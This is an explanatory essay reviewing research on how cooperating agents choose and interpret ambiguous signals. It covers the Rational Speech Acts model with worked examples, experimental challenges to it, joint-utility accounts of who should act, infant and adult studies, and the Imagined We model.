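# How Cooperating Agents Choose Ambiguous Signals: Joint Utility, Pragmatic Inference and the Limits of the Rational Speech Acts Model

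## The problem of choosing an ambiguous signal

Cooperative communication is communication between agents who want the same outcome, and it often uses very few words. Yun, Stacy and Gao (2021), in *The role of joint utility and pragmatic reasoning in cooperative communication*, give the example of a cook who asks a friend to fetch a pot from the stove top. When the friend reaches for it with bare hands, the cook says "hot", and the friend draws back and looks for gloves. The word could also describe the weather, and it doesn't mention gloves, but the friend understands that it refers to the pot and calls for action.

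*Modeling Communication to Coordinate Perspectives in Cooperation* (Stacy, Li et al., 2021) gives a similar example. Two people are sitting at a table when one exclaims "the glass!" and the other moves her glass away from the edge. In another setting, the same words could refer to a pair of spectacles or be a request for a refill.

In both cases the speaker could have used a longer, safer wording but chose not to. That choice makes sense only if the listener will fill in what was left out, so the speaker has to predict how the listener will interpret the word. The problem is to explain how a cooperating pair settles on the same thing when a word fits several.

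### Signalers, receivers and what they share

Researchers study this question with a game simple enough to calculate. Two agents, a signaler and a receiver, stand on a grid among colored shapes. One item is the target, and both agents benefit if either reaches it. The signaler knows which item is the target and may send a signal, usually one word for a color or a shape. The receiver sees the signal and acts on it. A signal is ambiguous, or "overloaded" in the papers, when it is literally true of more than one item. For example, "red" is ambiguous when the grid holds a red circle and a red square.

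The signaler can rely only on what the receiver will also take into account, so the two need common ground. *Common Ground* (Clark, 2025) defines this as everything that a set of people know, believe, perceive or assume and take themselves to share. Holding the same belief is not enough, as an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics* (2024) shows. Betty emails Fred and Barney separately to say that she will be in town. Each man now knows this, but neither knows that the other does. If she had written to both in one message, her visit would be common ground between them.

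In its strictest form, this condition requires an endless series of beliefs, because each person must also believe that the other believes it, and so on. For two people, Clark counts 30 propositions by the fourth level. Clark thinks it more plausible that people base their common ground on something shared, such as a spoken agreement. On the grid, the display that both agents look at can serve as that basis. It puts the items, the distances and any obstacles into common ground, while only the signaler knows the target. An obstacle that only the signaler could see would not help her choose a word, since the receiver could not reason from it.

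### Utility and softmax choice

Walking has a cost, so it matters which agent does it. The utility of an outcome is its reward minus its costs. If the target is worth 8 and each step costs 1, reaching it in two steps has a utility of 6. Individual utility counts only one agent's reward and costs, while joint utility is the pair's reward minus the costs of both agents' actions.

A signal's value comes from what the receiver does next. The usual measure is expected utility, the average utility of the receiver's possible actions, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a word sends the receiver to the target half the time and to a wrong item the other half, and each is two steps away. Reaching the target is worth 6 and reaching the wrong item is worth −2, so the word's expected utility is 2.

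Neither people nor the models of them always take the option with the highest utility. The models mostly use softmax choice, a rule under which the probability of an option rises exponentially with its utility. For an option *i* with utility $U_i$, the rule is

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{\alpha U_i}}{\sum_j e^{\alpha U_j}}$$

where the sum in the denominator runs over all the options and makes the probabilities add up to 1. The number α is the rationality parameter, which some of the papers write as β or λ. Franke and Degen, in *The softmax function*, set out how it behaves. At zero the utilities make no difference and every option is equally likely. As the parameter grows, choice approaches a strict policy of always taking the best option. With only two options, the formula reduces to

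$$P(\text{better option}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha d}}$$

where *d* is the gap between the two utilities.

A signaler might choose between sending the word just described, with an expected utility of 2, and walking to the target herself, with a utility of 1. She sends the word with probability 0.73 when her rationality parameter is 1 and 0.98 when it is 4.

Only the difference between the utilities matters, as Franke and Degen stress, so utilities of 102 and 101 would give the same result. Rescaling the utilities does change the result. If the signaler measures utility in dollars, at five cents a step, the difference shrinks to 0.05, and a rationality parameter of 4 gives the better option a probability of only 0.55. The parameter's value therefore means little without the units of utility, which matters here because both Yun and colleagues and Stacy and colleagues set it to 4. The odds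 between two options also do not depend on any third one, so giving the signaler another word lowers the probability of both existing options but leaves their ratio unchanged.

Softmax takes the utilities as given. To assign them, a modeler needs a theory of how the receiver will understand each word, and two traditions offer different theories.

### Reasoning about words

The pragmatic account comes from the philosophy of language. Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, treated talk as a kind of purposive, rational behavior. His Cooperative Principle holds that people in a conversation expect each other to contribute what its accepted purpose requires at that point. Its more specific maxims are to give as much information as the purpose needs and no more, to say what is true and supported by evidence, to be relevant, and to be clear. A listener who assumes that the speaker is following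 the principle can infer much that the speaker never said. In one of Grice's examples, a driver whose car has stopped says that he is out of petrol, and a passer-by answers that there is a garage round the corner. The answer would be irrelevant if the passer-by thought the garage was shut, so the driver may conclude that it is, or at least may be, open.

A listener can interpret an ambiguous signal by considering what the speaker could have said instead. Suppose the items are a green square, a green triangle and a purple square, and the signaler says "green". She could have identified the triangle by saying "triangle", but the green square has no unique feature, so the receiver can infer that she probably means the green square. Stacy, Yun and colleagues, in *Solving Signaling Ambiguity Through Cooperation*, describe this kind of communication as belief-driven, meaning that the signaler aims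 to change the receiver's beliefs with the most straightforward signal available. The Rational Speech Acts (RSA) model calculates such inferences by having speakers and listeners model each other when they choose and interpret words. *Must AI Spell It Out?* (2026) extends RSA to plan over time, applies it to short alerts in a time-critical task, and points out that listeners with different prior expectations can read the same ambiguous utterance differently.

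### Reasoning about the task

In the shared-agency account, the partners first consider which of them should do what for the best shared payoff, then read the signal in that light. In the kitchen, both people want the pot moved and nobody burned. The friend can help by protecting his hands, so the signal makes more sense as a warning about the pot than as a comment on the weather. Stacy and colleagues call this kind of communication action-driven because the receiver interprets a signal by asking what the signaler could reasonably want him to do. On a grid, the receiver considers which items would take each partner less effort before he weighs the words.

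The account draws on philosophy, economics and psychology. Gilbert (2009), in *Shared intention and personal intentions*, argues that people share an intention when, and only when, they are jointly committed to intend something "as a body". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* recounts her best-known example, in which Jack and Sue are walking together. If Jack goes so fast that Sue cannot keep up, she is entitled to rebuke him, which suggests to Gilbert that each owes it to the other to do their part in the walk. Michael Bratman replies that such obligations are common in joint activity but not essential to it. For example, two people can raid a village together, but because the raid is immoral, one has no right to complain that the other is slacking. The disagreement matters less for signaling games, because their rules give the partners a common payoff.

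Economics contributes the idea of team reasoning. Sugden (1993), in *Thinking as a Team*, started from behavior that self-interest explains badly, such as the voluntary contributions that pay for the whole of Britain's lifeboat service. A team reasoner asks what is best for us, rather than what is best for me given what the others do. The difference matters even when nobody has a reason to be selfish. Suppose two players each pick "high" or "low" without consulting. Both win a large prize if both pick high, both win a small one if both pick low, and they win nothing if they differ. Picking high is sensible for a player who expects the other to pick high, but the same is true of low, so individual reasoning cannot settle the choice. A player who asks what the pair should do picks high at once. Colman and Gold (2017), in *Team reasoning*, base their central case for the theory on this kind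 of game, since orthodox game theory cannot explain why people choose the outcome that is best for everyone. Ambiguous signals pose the same type of problem because a reading is useful only if both partners adopt it.

*Team reasoning and intentional cooperation for mutual benefit* (Sugden, 2014) describes team members as pursuing common interests but does not require them to maximize a common utility function, so Sugden should not be credited with the whole of the joint-utility calculation. In the earlier essay, however, Sugden was inclined to think that rational choice has no meaning until one has specified the unit of agency. This bears directly on the models, because the softmax formula is also incomplete until someone decides whether the *U* in the exponent belongs to one agent or to the pair.

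Some psychologists claim that people are built to think this way. In *Shared intentionality*, Tomasello and Carpenter (2007) compare chimpanzees with one- and two-year-old children. They argue that shared intentionality, the capacity to take part in joint goals and joint attention, turns the manipulation of others into cooperative communication and mere group activity into collaboration. On this view, partners can look at the task from above, as if planning for both at once.

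### Compatible accounts, disputed credit

People can in principle reason in both ways. Grice stated the maxims as if the purpose of talk were the efficient exchange of information, then conceded that this was too narrow and that the scheme should also cover influencing and directing what others do. He compared the maxims to everyday expectations in joint work. A person mending a car who needs four screws expects a helper to pass four, and a person baking a cake who needs sugar does not expect salt. In *Origins of Human Communication*, Tomasello explicitly describes shared intentionality as the structure that makes Grice's cooperative conversation possible. Yun and colleagues call the two lines of reasoning independent but complementary, and the 2021 simulations by Stacy and colleagues include a model that combines them.

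The dispute is over whether pragmatic inference or joint utility explains how a pair resolves an ambiguity. The cook's "hot" cannot settle it, because a friend who asks why the cook would bother to say so and a friend who asks what the pair needs from him both end up looking for gloves. Showing that context matters is not enough either, because a pragmatic model already includes the receiver's prior expectations, and a modeler could put the division of labor there. Such a model might well make the right predictions, but part of the explanation would then come from comparing effort as well as words. Distinguishing the two accounts requires situations where they favor different signals or readings, or where one of them favors none.

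### A four-item layout

The difference can be calculated on a small grid of four items, one for each combination of two colors and two shapes. The target is the red circle. The layout is invented for illustration, but the payoffs follow the simulations of Stacy and colleagues.

| Item | Receiver's steps | Signaler's steps |
|---|---|---|
| Red circle (target) | 4 | 12 |
| Red square | 4 | more than 4 |
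| Purple square | 4 | more than 4 |
| Purple circle | 4, or 10 with the barrier beside the receiver | 4, or 10 with the barrier beside the signaler |

The purple circle lies halfway between the two agents. A barrier beside one of them adds a 6-step detour to that agent's path to the purple circle without changing any other distance. The purple circle is the critical item because moving the barrier changes which agent can reach it in fewer steps.

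Reaching the target adds 8 to the pair's joint utility, and each step by either agent subtracts 1. Reaching a wrong item adds nothing, and the steps still count. Both agents can see the items and the barrier, but only the signaler knows the target. She moves first and may either walk or name one feature, which subtracts nothing. "Red" is true of the target and the red square, and "circle" is true of the target and the purple circle.

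## How the Rational Speech Acts model predicts a signal

In the Rational Speech Acts model, a word has higher utility the more probability a listener who heard it would give to the object the speaker means. *Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games* (Frank and Goodman, 2012) set out the model for single words and displays of three objects, and most later versions keep its structure. Researchers in this field call the signaler the speaker and the receiver the listener.

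### The three layers

Let *C* be the set of objects in view, *r* one of those objects and *w* a word. Write $|w|$ for the number of objects in *C* that the word is true of. The bottom layer is a literal listener, who knows what words mean but does not think about why the speaker chose one. He spreads his belief evenly over the objects that the word fits:

$$L_0(r \mid w) = \begin{cases} 1/|w| & \text{if } w \text{ is true of } r \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

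The middle layer is a speaker who knows which object she means and expects a literal listener. Her utility for a word is its informativeness minus its cost:

$$U(w; r) = \ln L_0(r \mid w) - D(w)$$

Frank and Goodman measure informativeness by surprisal, the negative logarithm of a probability, which is higher for less probable things. A good word makes the intended object unsurprising to the listener. The logarithm of the probability the listener gives that object is 0 for a word that fits only the intended object, −0.69 for a word that fits two objects and −1.10 for a word that fits three. For a false word it is minus infinity, so the speaker never uses one. In *Reasoning in Reference Games*, Franke and Degen (2016) derive the same quantity as a measure of the distance between what the speaker knows and what the listener would believe. The other term, $D(w)$, is the effort of saying the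 word, which might depend on its length or rarity.

The speaker then chooses by softmax over the vocabulary *V*, with rationality parameter α:

$$S_1(w \mid r) = \frac{e^{\alpha U(w; r)}}{\sum_{w' \in V} e^{\alpha U(w'; r)}}$$

Frank and Goodman set α to 1 and assume that all words cost the same. The exponential then undoes the logarithm, the costs cancel, and for any word that is true of *r* the rule becomes

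$$S_1(w \mid r) = \frac{1/|w|}{\sum_{w' \text{ true of } r} 1/|w'|}$$

A word that fits one object is therefore twice as likely as a word that fits two.

The top layer is a pragmatic listener, who hears the word and works back to what the speaker probably meant. He does so by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence:

$$L_1(r \mid w) = \frac{S_1(w \mid r)\,P(r)}{\sum_{r' \in C} S_1(w \mid r')\,P(r')}$$

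Here $P(r)$ is the prior, which is the probability that the speaker will refer to *r*, judged before she says anything. It can reflect anything that makes her likely to mention an object, such as a striking color or the topic of the conversation. Frank and Goodman could not calculate it in advance, so they measured it by asking people. The prior enters only at this layer, because their literal listener treats all matching objects alike.

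### A blue square, a blue circle and a green square

Suppose these three objects are on display and the speaker may say "blue", "green", "square" or "circle". "Circle" and "green" each pick out one object, while "blue" and "square" each fit two. With α at 1 and equal word costs, the speaker chooses her word with these probabilities:

| Object she means | "blue" | "square" | "circle" | "green" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
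| Blue square | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| Blue circle | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 0 |
| Green square | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 |

A speaker who means the blue circle has a better word than "blue", so she says "blue" only a third of the time. For the blue square she has nothing better, and she says "blue" half the time. A listener who hears "blue", and who started with no preference among the objects, compares those two numbers:

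$$L_1(\text{blue square} \mid \text{"blue"}) = \frac{1/2}{1/2 + 1/3} = 0.6$$

The blue circle gets the remaining 0.4. This is a mild preference, where an ideal Gricean listener would be certain.

The listener's preference for the blue square grows with α, the rationality he attributes to the speaker. The probability of the blue square is $(2^{\alpha}+1)/(2^{\alpha}+3)$, which is 0.5 when α is 0 and 0.89 when α is 4. An uneven prior can cancel the inference. When α is 1 and the blue circle is one and a half times as likely as the blue square to come up, the listener is back at 0.5, and if the circle is any likelier he favors it. Word cost can also cancel the inference. If "circle" costs 0.69 more than the other words, it is no better for the speaker than "blue", and hearing "blue" no longer favors the square. Franke and Degen give an everyday example of the effect of word cost. "I hurt my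 finger" suggests that the finger was not the thumb, because "thumb" is a short and obvious word. "I hurt my toe" does much less to rule out the big toe, because "big toe" comes to mind less readily.

A modeler can also add a second speaker who reasons about the pragmatic listener, a second listener who reasons about that speaker, and so on. In this example, the second pragmatic listener assigns the blue square a probability of 0.64, and further layers bring it closer to two-thirds but never above it. Raising α from 1 to 2 gives 0.71 without extra layers.

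### Displays where recursion gains nothing

The inference from "blue" depends on the blue circle having a word that fits no other item, while the blue square has no such word. The four-item layout lacks this asymmetry because every word fits two items.

The literal listener gives 0.5 to each item that a word fits. A speaker who means the red circle is therefore indifferent between "red" and "circle" and says each half the time. A speaker who means the red square does the same with "red" and "square". Since the speaker is equally likely to say "red" for either item, a pragmatic listener with an even prior who hears "red" gives each item 0.5, as the literal listener does.

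Adding layers of reasoning cannot break the tie, because a second speaker would face a listener with the same beliefs as the one the first speaker faced. Her utilities and choices would therefore be the same, and so would the beliefs of the listener above her. Changing the rationality parameter α makes no difference either, since softmax gives options with equal utility equal probability at any α. An uneven prior would break the tie, but the preference would then come entirely from the prior rather than from reasoning about words.

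### Starting from a literal speaker

Some later papers begin the chain with a literal speaker, who picks at random among the words that are true of her object. The first listener then uses Bayes' rule to infer the object from her word. Degen and Franke work through both starting points in *Optimal Reasoning About Referential Expressions*.

In the three-object example, starting the chain with a literal speaker removes the first listener's inference. Each blue object has two true words, so a literal speaker says "blue" half the time for either one, and the listener gives each a probability of 0.5. He is sensitive to how many true words an object has but not to how informative they are. If the rules forbid the speaker to say "square", a literal speaker always calls the blue square "blue" but still calls the blue circle "blue" only half the time, so the listener gives the blue square a probability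 of two-thirds. The ordinary RSA listener would give it 0.75. With all four words available, the chain that starts with a literal speaker reaches 0.6 only after another speaker and another listener.

*Biases and labeling in iterative pragmatic reasoning* (Stevens, 2017) compared the predictions of eight variants of the model with the choices of 79 speakers and 91 listeners. It measured the fit by root mean square error, which is roughly the typical gap between predicted and observed proportions. The best variant began with a literal listener and had an error of 0.06 for speakers and 0.18 for listeners. Every variant that began with a literal speaker had an error of at least 0.23 for speakers, although the lowest error for listeners was 0.20. The starting point therefore affected how well the model predicted speakers' word choices much more than how well it predicted listeners' interpretations.

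The best variant also included a bias toward nouns. When Stevens asked people to describe an object with the first word that came to mind, they named its shape two-thirds of the time. Giving the literal listener the salience prior instead of an even one made the predictions worse.

### The 2012 experiment

Frank and Goodman tested the speaker and listener equations on separate groups, 745 people in all, recruited through the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk. Each person completed one trial with three objects. The objects differed on two of three dimensions (color, shape and texture), and the researchers varied how many shared the target's features, which produced seven types of display.

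The 206 people in the speaker group saw one object marked and bet on which word a speaker would use for it. The 276 salience raters were told that someone had used an unfamiliar word to refer to one of the objects, and their bets on which object it was supplied the prior. The 263 listeners made the same bet after seeing a real word, such as "blue". Each participant's bets had to add up to 100, so the researchers could compare them directly with the model's probabilities.

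The speaker equation's predictions correlated with the speakers' average bets at 0.98. When Frank and Goodman combined the equation with the measured prior, its predictions correlated with the listeners' bets at 0.99. Some of that agreement was easy to get, because a word that fits only one object, or does not fit an object at all, leaves nothing to infer. Without those cases, where the model predicts 0 or 100, the correlation was 0.87. The salience ratings alone barely correlated with the listeners' bets (0.19), so the model's accuracy appeared to come mostly from reasoning about the speaker.

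### The challenge from a simpler model

The 2012 paper compared RSA with the data but not with a rival model. *Reevaluating pragmatic reasoning in language games* (Sikos, Venhuizen and colleagues, 2021) added the obvious rival, a listener who does not consider what else the speaker could have said. This listener rules out the objects that the word does not fit and divides belief among the rest according to the prior alone, which is what the RSA listener does when α is 0.

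Sikos and colleagues found that the word identified one object outright in about a third of the original trials, and that reasoning could not resolve the ambiguity in about 40%. Only about 17% had the structure of the three-object example, where reasoning about alternatives favors a single object. A high correlation over the whole set is therefore weak evidence that listeners reason in this way. The weak correlation with salience was also misleading, because salience ratings cover all the objects, including those that the word rules out. In the new data, salience and listener choices again correlated weakly overall (0.15), but the correlation was 0.70 in the displays where RSA and the simpler model disagree.

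Their first experiment covered 24 conditions and kept data from 3,374 people, again with one trial each. The simpler model fitted the listeners' responses better than RSA did. With predictions of 0 and 100 left out, the correlation was 0.61 for the simpler model and 0.52 for RSA, and in the displays where the models disagree it was 0.84 for the simpler model and 0.69 for RSA.

Much of this comes from one kind of display, in which the objects are two identical blue boots and a blue mitt, and the word is "blue". A speaker who meant the mitt could have said "mitt", so with an even prior RSA gives the mitt a probability of only 0.24. But 69% of salience raters chose the mitt. Using those ratings as the prior raises RSA's figure to 0.58, while the simpler model gives 0.69. Among listeners, 79% chose the mitt. RSA correlated well with choices in displays like this one, but only because the prior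 outweighed the reasoning about words.

The displays that match the three-object example gave a more interesting result. They held, for instance, a blue boot, a blue mitt and a green boot. Pragmatic reasoning favors the blue boot whether the word is "blue" or "boot". With an even prior, RSA gives it 0.60 and the simpler model 0.50. The proportions of listeners who chose it were as follows:

| Word | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
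|---|---|---|---|
| Color word ("blue") | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Shape word ("boot") | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.37 |

The color-word figures in the second and third experiments are close to RSA's prediction. The shape-word figures are all below one half, even in the third experiment, which tried to motivate people with a story about a bomb they had to help disarm. Neither model can produce this difference between color and shape words, since each word fits two objects and the prior is the same. Sikos and colleagues suggest that people expect a noun when someone refers to an object in one word, and that an unexpected adjective prompts them to think about why the speaker chose it.

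Speakers did much better, and their choices correlated with the RSA speaker equation at 0.93. Only 6% of those describing the blue mitt said "blue", and only 10% of those describing the green boot said "boot". For the blue boot, 32% said "blue" and 68% said "boot". By Bayes' rule, a listener with an even prior who knew these rates would choose the blue boot 84% of the time on hearing "blue" and 87% on hearing "boot". Real listeners were far from these figures, so they did not use most of the information in the speakers' choices.

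The result comes from strangers who each answered one question for a small payment, typically in well under a minute. Sikos and colleagues quote a 2016 paper in which Frank and co-authors had already acknowledged that one-shot games remove much of the context that prompts pragmatic inference. The challenge still holds for the 2012 correlations, which support the RSA speaker much more firmly than the RSA listener.

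### How deeply people reason

Experiments with repeated trials leave more room for inference and let researchers compare individuals. Degen and Franke gave people 36 trials each with pictures of monsters and robots in hats and scarves, and limited which features the speaker could name. In the three-object example, their simple game would forbid the word "square" and their complex game would forbid "green". A listener who hears "blue" should choose the blue square in both games. In the simple game, he can reach that choice by assuming that the speaker picks true words at random. In the complex game, he has to assume that she tries to be informative.

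Listeners chose the right object 79% of the time in the simple game and 54% in the complex one. A second group played the speaker. In the simple game, their task corresponded to describing the blue circle, and they chose the unambiguous word 95% of the time.

The complex game required harder reasoning from speakers, and it resembles the signaler's problem on the grid. The speaker means the blue square, and both of her words, "blue" and "square", fit two objects. "Blue" is the better choice because "square" is the only word available for the green square, and a pragmatic listener would therefore take "square" to mean the green one. A speaker who anticipates this should prefer "blue", with probability 0.64 when α is 1. The basic RSA speaker expects a literal listener and splits evenly between the two words. People chose "blue" 50% of the time and "square" 47%, so on this evidence they do not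 anticipate a pragmatic listener when they choose between two ambiguous words.

Averages can hide differences between people. In the three-object example, a group of five in which four people guess and one always makes the inference would also choose the blue square 60% of the time. Franke and Degen therefore compared a population of identical RSA reasoners with a mixture of three types of listener: literal listeners, listeners who reason about a literal speaker, and listeners who reason about an informative speaker. They did the same for speakers, using corresponding types. The mixture predicted the data better, especially for listeners.

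Mayn and Demberg (2026), in *Sources of individual variability in a pragmatic reference game*, found the same kind of variation among 254 participants. They also tested many of the participants on logical reasoning, working memory and Theory of Mind, the ability to work out what other people think and feel. Those who scored higher in logical reasoning and Theory of Mind drew more pragmatic inferences, but working memory had no clear effect.

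The middle type, the listener who reasons about a literal speaker, may not describe how anyone actually thinks. In an earlier study, Mayn and Demberg told participants that the speaker was a simple computer program and explained how it picked true messages. Participants should then have used the difference in available words to solve the simple game, but they interpreted the messages literally. People who solve only the simple game are probably doing something else that happens to fail on the complex one.

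Mayn (2026), in *The Dynamics of Pragmatics*, asked participants to explain their choices and found that features of the monster-and-robot pictures led some of them to the right object without any pragmatic inference. The pictures may therefore account for some of the 79% of correct answers in the simple game. Mayn and Demberg used plain colored shapes, which were less prone to this problem.

Listeners also adjust to the speaker. *Beliefs About the Speaker's Reasoning Ability Influence Pragmatic Interpretation*, a 2025 study, compared child and adult speakers in a reference game and found that listeners' interpretations depended on how well they thought the speaker could reason. Mayn likewise found that people may take the same ambiguous message literally or read more into it depending on how competent and cooperative the speaker seems, and that they revise this judgment quickly during the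 game. RSA can represent some of this through α. A listener who thinks the speaker chooses her words carelessly uses a low α, and the probability he assigns on hearing "blue" moves from 0.6 back toward 0.5.

### A search for better listener models

In the largest recent study of reference games, AI agents did most of the modeling. Prystawski, Mukherjee and colleagues, including Frank and Goodman, describe the system in *Automating the science of mind using agent-driven theory discovery and experimentation* (2026). Its agents propose models of the listener as short programs, criticize their fit, choose the displays that best distinguish the models and run the experiments online. The study started with 50,587 trials from five earlier papers, including trials from Sikos and colleagues, and added nine short experiments with 1,659 participants.

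The best model adds one round of recursion to the three equations above, so its listener reasons about a speaker who reasons about a pragmatic listener. The listener also has a salience prior that favors objects with more features. When a word fits three or four objects, a special rule steers him toward the object with the fewest features or the one with the most. In a preregistered follow-up with 1,108 new participants, this model predicted choices better than the best of the models the search started from.

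This is only a partial answer to Sikos and colleagues, and Prystawski and colleagues do not present it as one. The winning model has 17 parameters, compared with at most seven for the models drawn from the earlier data. The researchers could remove five of its mechanisms with almost no loss of fit, but much of the remaining complexity was necessary. The model's success shows that the textbook listener is incomplete, but not how much of the improvement comes from deeper reasoning about words and how much from the salience prior and the special rule, which are the kind of non-pragmatic influence Sikos and colleagues had pointed to.

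### What the basic model leaves out

In all of these experiments, the listener's task ends when he picks an object. Franke and Degen explain that signaling games in general give the listener a set of acts to choose from, but in a reference game each act is the choice of an object. Both players get 1 if he picks the right object and 0 if he picks a wrong one. The object's distance does not affect the payoff. The only cost in the basic model is $D(w)$, the cost of the word, which Frank and Goodman held constant.

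The model also fixes the roles of speaker and listener, so it cannot represent the choice of which partner should act. Sikos and colleagues open their paper with an example that depends on that choice. A dinner guest says "Pass the fish" when there are two fish dishes on the table, and the host infers that she means the one closer to him, because she would not ask for a dish that was already near her. "Fish" fits both dishes equally well, so if it is the only word under consideration, the basic model gives each dish a probability of 0.5, unless the modeler chooses a prior that already favors the dish near the host.

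Finally, the speaker can only choose among words, so the model cannot predict when she would fetch the object herself instead of speaking. Later versions fill some of these gaps. Acting RSA lets the signaler walk and accounts for the effort, and other models value a word by what the listener does after hearing it. The basic model has no term for the barrier in the four-item layout, so it predicts that a speaker who means the red circle will say "red" half the time and "circle" half the time, wherever the barrier stands.

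## How joint utility narrows what a signal can mean

Joint utility makes an ambiguous signal clearer by reducing the number of items the receiver has to consider. If the signaler can reach an item in fewer steps than the receiver, the pair does better when she fetches it herself, so she has little reason to ask for it. The receiver can then ignore that item even when the signal fits it. The dinner host uses the same reasoning to work out which fish dish his guest wants.

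### From walking costs to an interpretation

The calculation takes four steps:

1. For each item, count the steps that each agent would need to reach it.
2. Assign responsibility for the item to the agent who needs fewer steps.
3. Drop the items that are the signaler's responsibility.
4. Read the signal as referring to one of the items that remain.

The reward is the same whoever reaches the target, so comparing steps gives the same answer as comparing joint utilities. Let *M* be the set of items that the receiver can reach in fewer steps than the signaler. If he has no other information, he spreads his belief evenly over the items in *M* that the word fits:

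$$P(x \mid w) = \begin{cases} 1/|w \cap M| & \text{if } x \text{ is in } M \text{ and } w \text{ is true of } x \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

This is the literal listener of the RSA model with a shorter list of items. In the four-item layout, the length of the list depends on the barrier:

| | Barrier beside the receiver | Barrier beside the signaler |
|---|---|---|
| Steps to the purple circle (receiver, signaler) | 10, 4 | 4, 10 |
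| Responsible for the purple circle | Signaler | Receiver |
| Items left for the receiver | Red circle, red square, purple square | All four |
| "Circle" can mean | Red circle | Red circle or purple circle |
| "Red" can mean | Red circle or red square | Red circle or red square |
| Expected joint utility of "circle" | 4 | 0 |
| Expected joint utility of "red" | 0 | 0 |

When the barrier is beside the receiver, "circle" brings him to the target in 4 steps, for a joint utility of 4. "Red" is equally likely to send him to the target or to the red square, so its average utility is 0. If the signaler walked the 12 steps herself, the joint utility would be −4. With a rationality parameter of 1, she says "circle" 98% of the time. When the barrier is beside her, no item is ruled out and the two words are equally good choices.

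The barrier never lies on either agent's path to the red circle, but it changes the best word for the circle. Yun and colleagues propose that people consider responsibility before words, and they tested this idea on human signalers.

The receiver learns something from the request itself. If the four items start out equally likely, the purple circle has a probability of 25%. When the barrier is beside the receiver, any word from the signaler lowers that to zero. Ruling out an item makes a word clearer only if that item shares a feature with the target, as the purple circle does here.

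Removing the purple circle also makes pragmatic reasoning useful. The three remaining items have the same structure as the blue square, blue circle and green square that RSA handles well. A receiver who hears "red" can infer that the signaler probably means the red square, because she could have identified the red circle by saying "circle".

### Infants who hear an ambiguous request

Very young children are sensitive to what the person making a request could do for herself. In *21-Month-olds understand the cooperative logic of requests*, Grosse, Moll and Tomasello (2010) tested 48 infants in three conditions of 16. An adult showed the infant a flashlight and two identical-looking batteries, and demonstrated that only one of them worked, so that the choice would matter. A second adult then put one battery on the table in front of the first adult and the other on a table 1.5 meters away, out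 of her reach. The infant sat 2.3 meters from each table.

The first adult picked up the flashlight and said "Give me the battery, please!" She wore a visor, so the infant could not see which battery she was looking at. The word "battery" fitted both equally well. In one condition, she had a free hand and could easily have taken the near battery herself. In another, she held the flashlight in one hand and a basket in the other, so she needed help with either battery. In the third, she did not ask for a battery but told the infant to take one and put it in. Each infant had up to four trials with different objects.

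Infants chose the far object in 49% of trials when the adult had a free hand, and in 23% both when her hands were occupied and when she made no request. They were therefore sensitive to what she could reach, but this did not reliably resolve the ambiguity, since they never chose the far object in a clear majority of trials. Grosse and colleagues attribute this to a general preference for the near object, which took less effort to deliver because it was closer to both the adult and the flashlight.

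Grosse and colleagues considered a simpler explanation, that infants just expect adults to act efficiently. On this account, an adult who wanted the near battery would have taken it, so she must want the far one. They raise two objections. First, infants seemed to save their own effort when the adult's hands were occupied or when she made no request, and the efficiency account does not explain how they decide whose effort counts. Second, adults often ask children for things they could easily pick up themselves.

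Joint utility offers an answer to the first objection because it always includes both people's effort. When the adult has a free hand, she can get the near battery with almost no effort, so only the far one is worth requesting. When her hands are full, the infant has to fetch whichever battery they use, and the near one takes less effort for the pair. The second objection is harder to answer. If people often request things within their own reach, a request is only probabilistic evidence that the item is the listener's responsibility.

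Adults also have reasons to involve a partner besides saving effort. In *Crazy for you! Understanding Utility in Joint Actions*, adults could solve a task alone or with a partner. They preferred to act together even though coordinating made them individually less efficient. Someone with that preference might ask for an item that she could more easily fetch herself.

### Adults who minimize a pair's total cost

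The calculation also assumes that cooperating people minimize the sum of their costs. They might instead minimize only their own costs or only their partner's. In *Rationality in Joint Action*, Török, Pomiechowska and colleagues (2019) separated these possibilities with a task on a tabletop touch screen. A wall with two gaps divided the screen. One person dragged a picture of a ball to a gap, and a partner standing opposite dragged it from there to the goal. Barriers on either side of the wall changed the length of each route.

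The person who moved first chose the gap, and so decided how far both would have to move. In some layouts, the gap nearer to the first mover lay on the shorter total route. In others, the shorter total route went through the farther gap. In the remaining layouts, the totals were equal, and the choice only determined who did more of the work. The study compared 12 pairs of strangers with 24 people who did both halves of the task alone:

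| Layout | Choice | Alone | In pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near gap gives the shorter total route | Near gap | 88% | 85% |
| Far gap gives the shorter total route | Far gap | 80% | 97% |
| Both routes equally long | Far gap | 33% | 79% |

In pairs, most of the first movers' choices minimized the two people's total effort. First movers who cared only about their own effort would always have chosen the near gap, and those who cared only about their partner's would have chosen the far one. When both gaps took the same total effort, first movers usually took the larger share themselves.

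That last result is also evidence against the possibility that first movers planned the route as if they were alone, because people who were alone favored the near gap when the routes were equal. Török and colleagues did not determine whether people add up two individual costs or use a shortcut, such as imagining themselves doing the whole sequence. In *Computing Joint Action Costs*, Török, Stanciu and colleagues (2021) examined the calculation more closely and concluded that partners minimize the sum of their individual costs.

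No one had to interpret a signal in the 2019 task, and the second person could see where the ball was. A receiver on the grid has a harder problem because he has to expect the signaler to divide the items as he does, and the evidence for that expectation is weaker. In a doctoral dissertation, Török (2021) asked people online to choose the same object as a partner, without communication or feedback. Joint cost affected their choices only moderately, and only some participants recognized the option with the lowest joint cost as a natural choice for coordinating.

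### The Imagined We

Stacy and colleagues built the shared-agency account into a model called the Imagined We. It starts from an imaginary single mind that knows everything both agents know and controls what they both do. Such a mind would not need signals. Real agents can each imagine this mind and do what it would have them do, but they may imagine it differently. In the model, agents use signals to make their two versions match.

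The imagined mind has joint beliefs *b*, joint desires *d* and joint intentions *i*, and the intentions depend on the other two:

$$P(mind_{we}) = P(b_{we})\,P(d_{we})\,P(i_{we} \mid b_{we}, d_{we})$$

It contains only common ground. On the grid, both agents know where the items are and want the reward, so the only thing missing from the shared mind is the goal, meaning which item to reach. The signaler knows the true target, $g^*$, and chooses a signal *s* by softmax with rationality parameter β:

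$$P(s \mid g^*) \propto e^{\beta\, \mathbb{E}[U(s, g^*)]}$$

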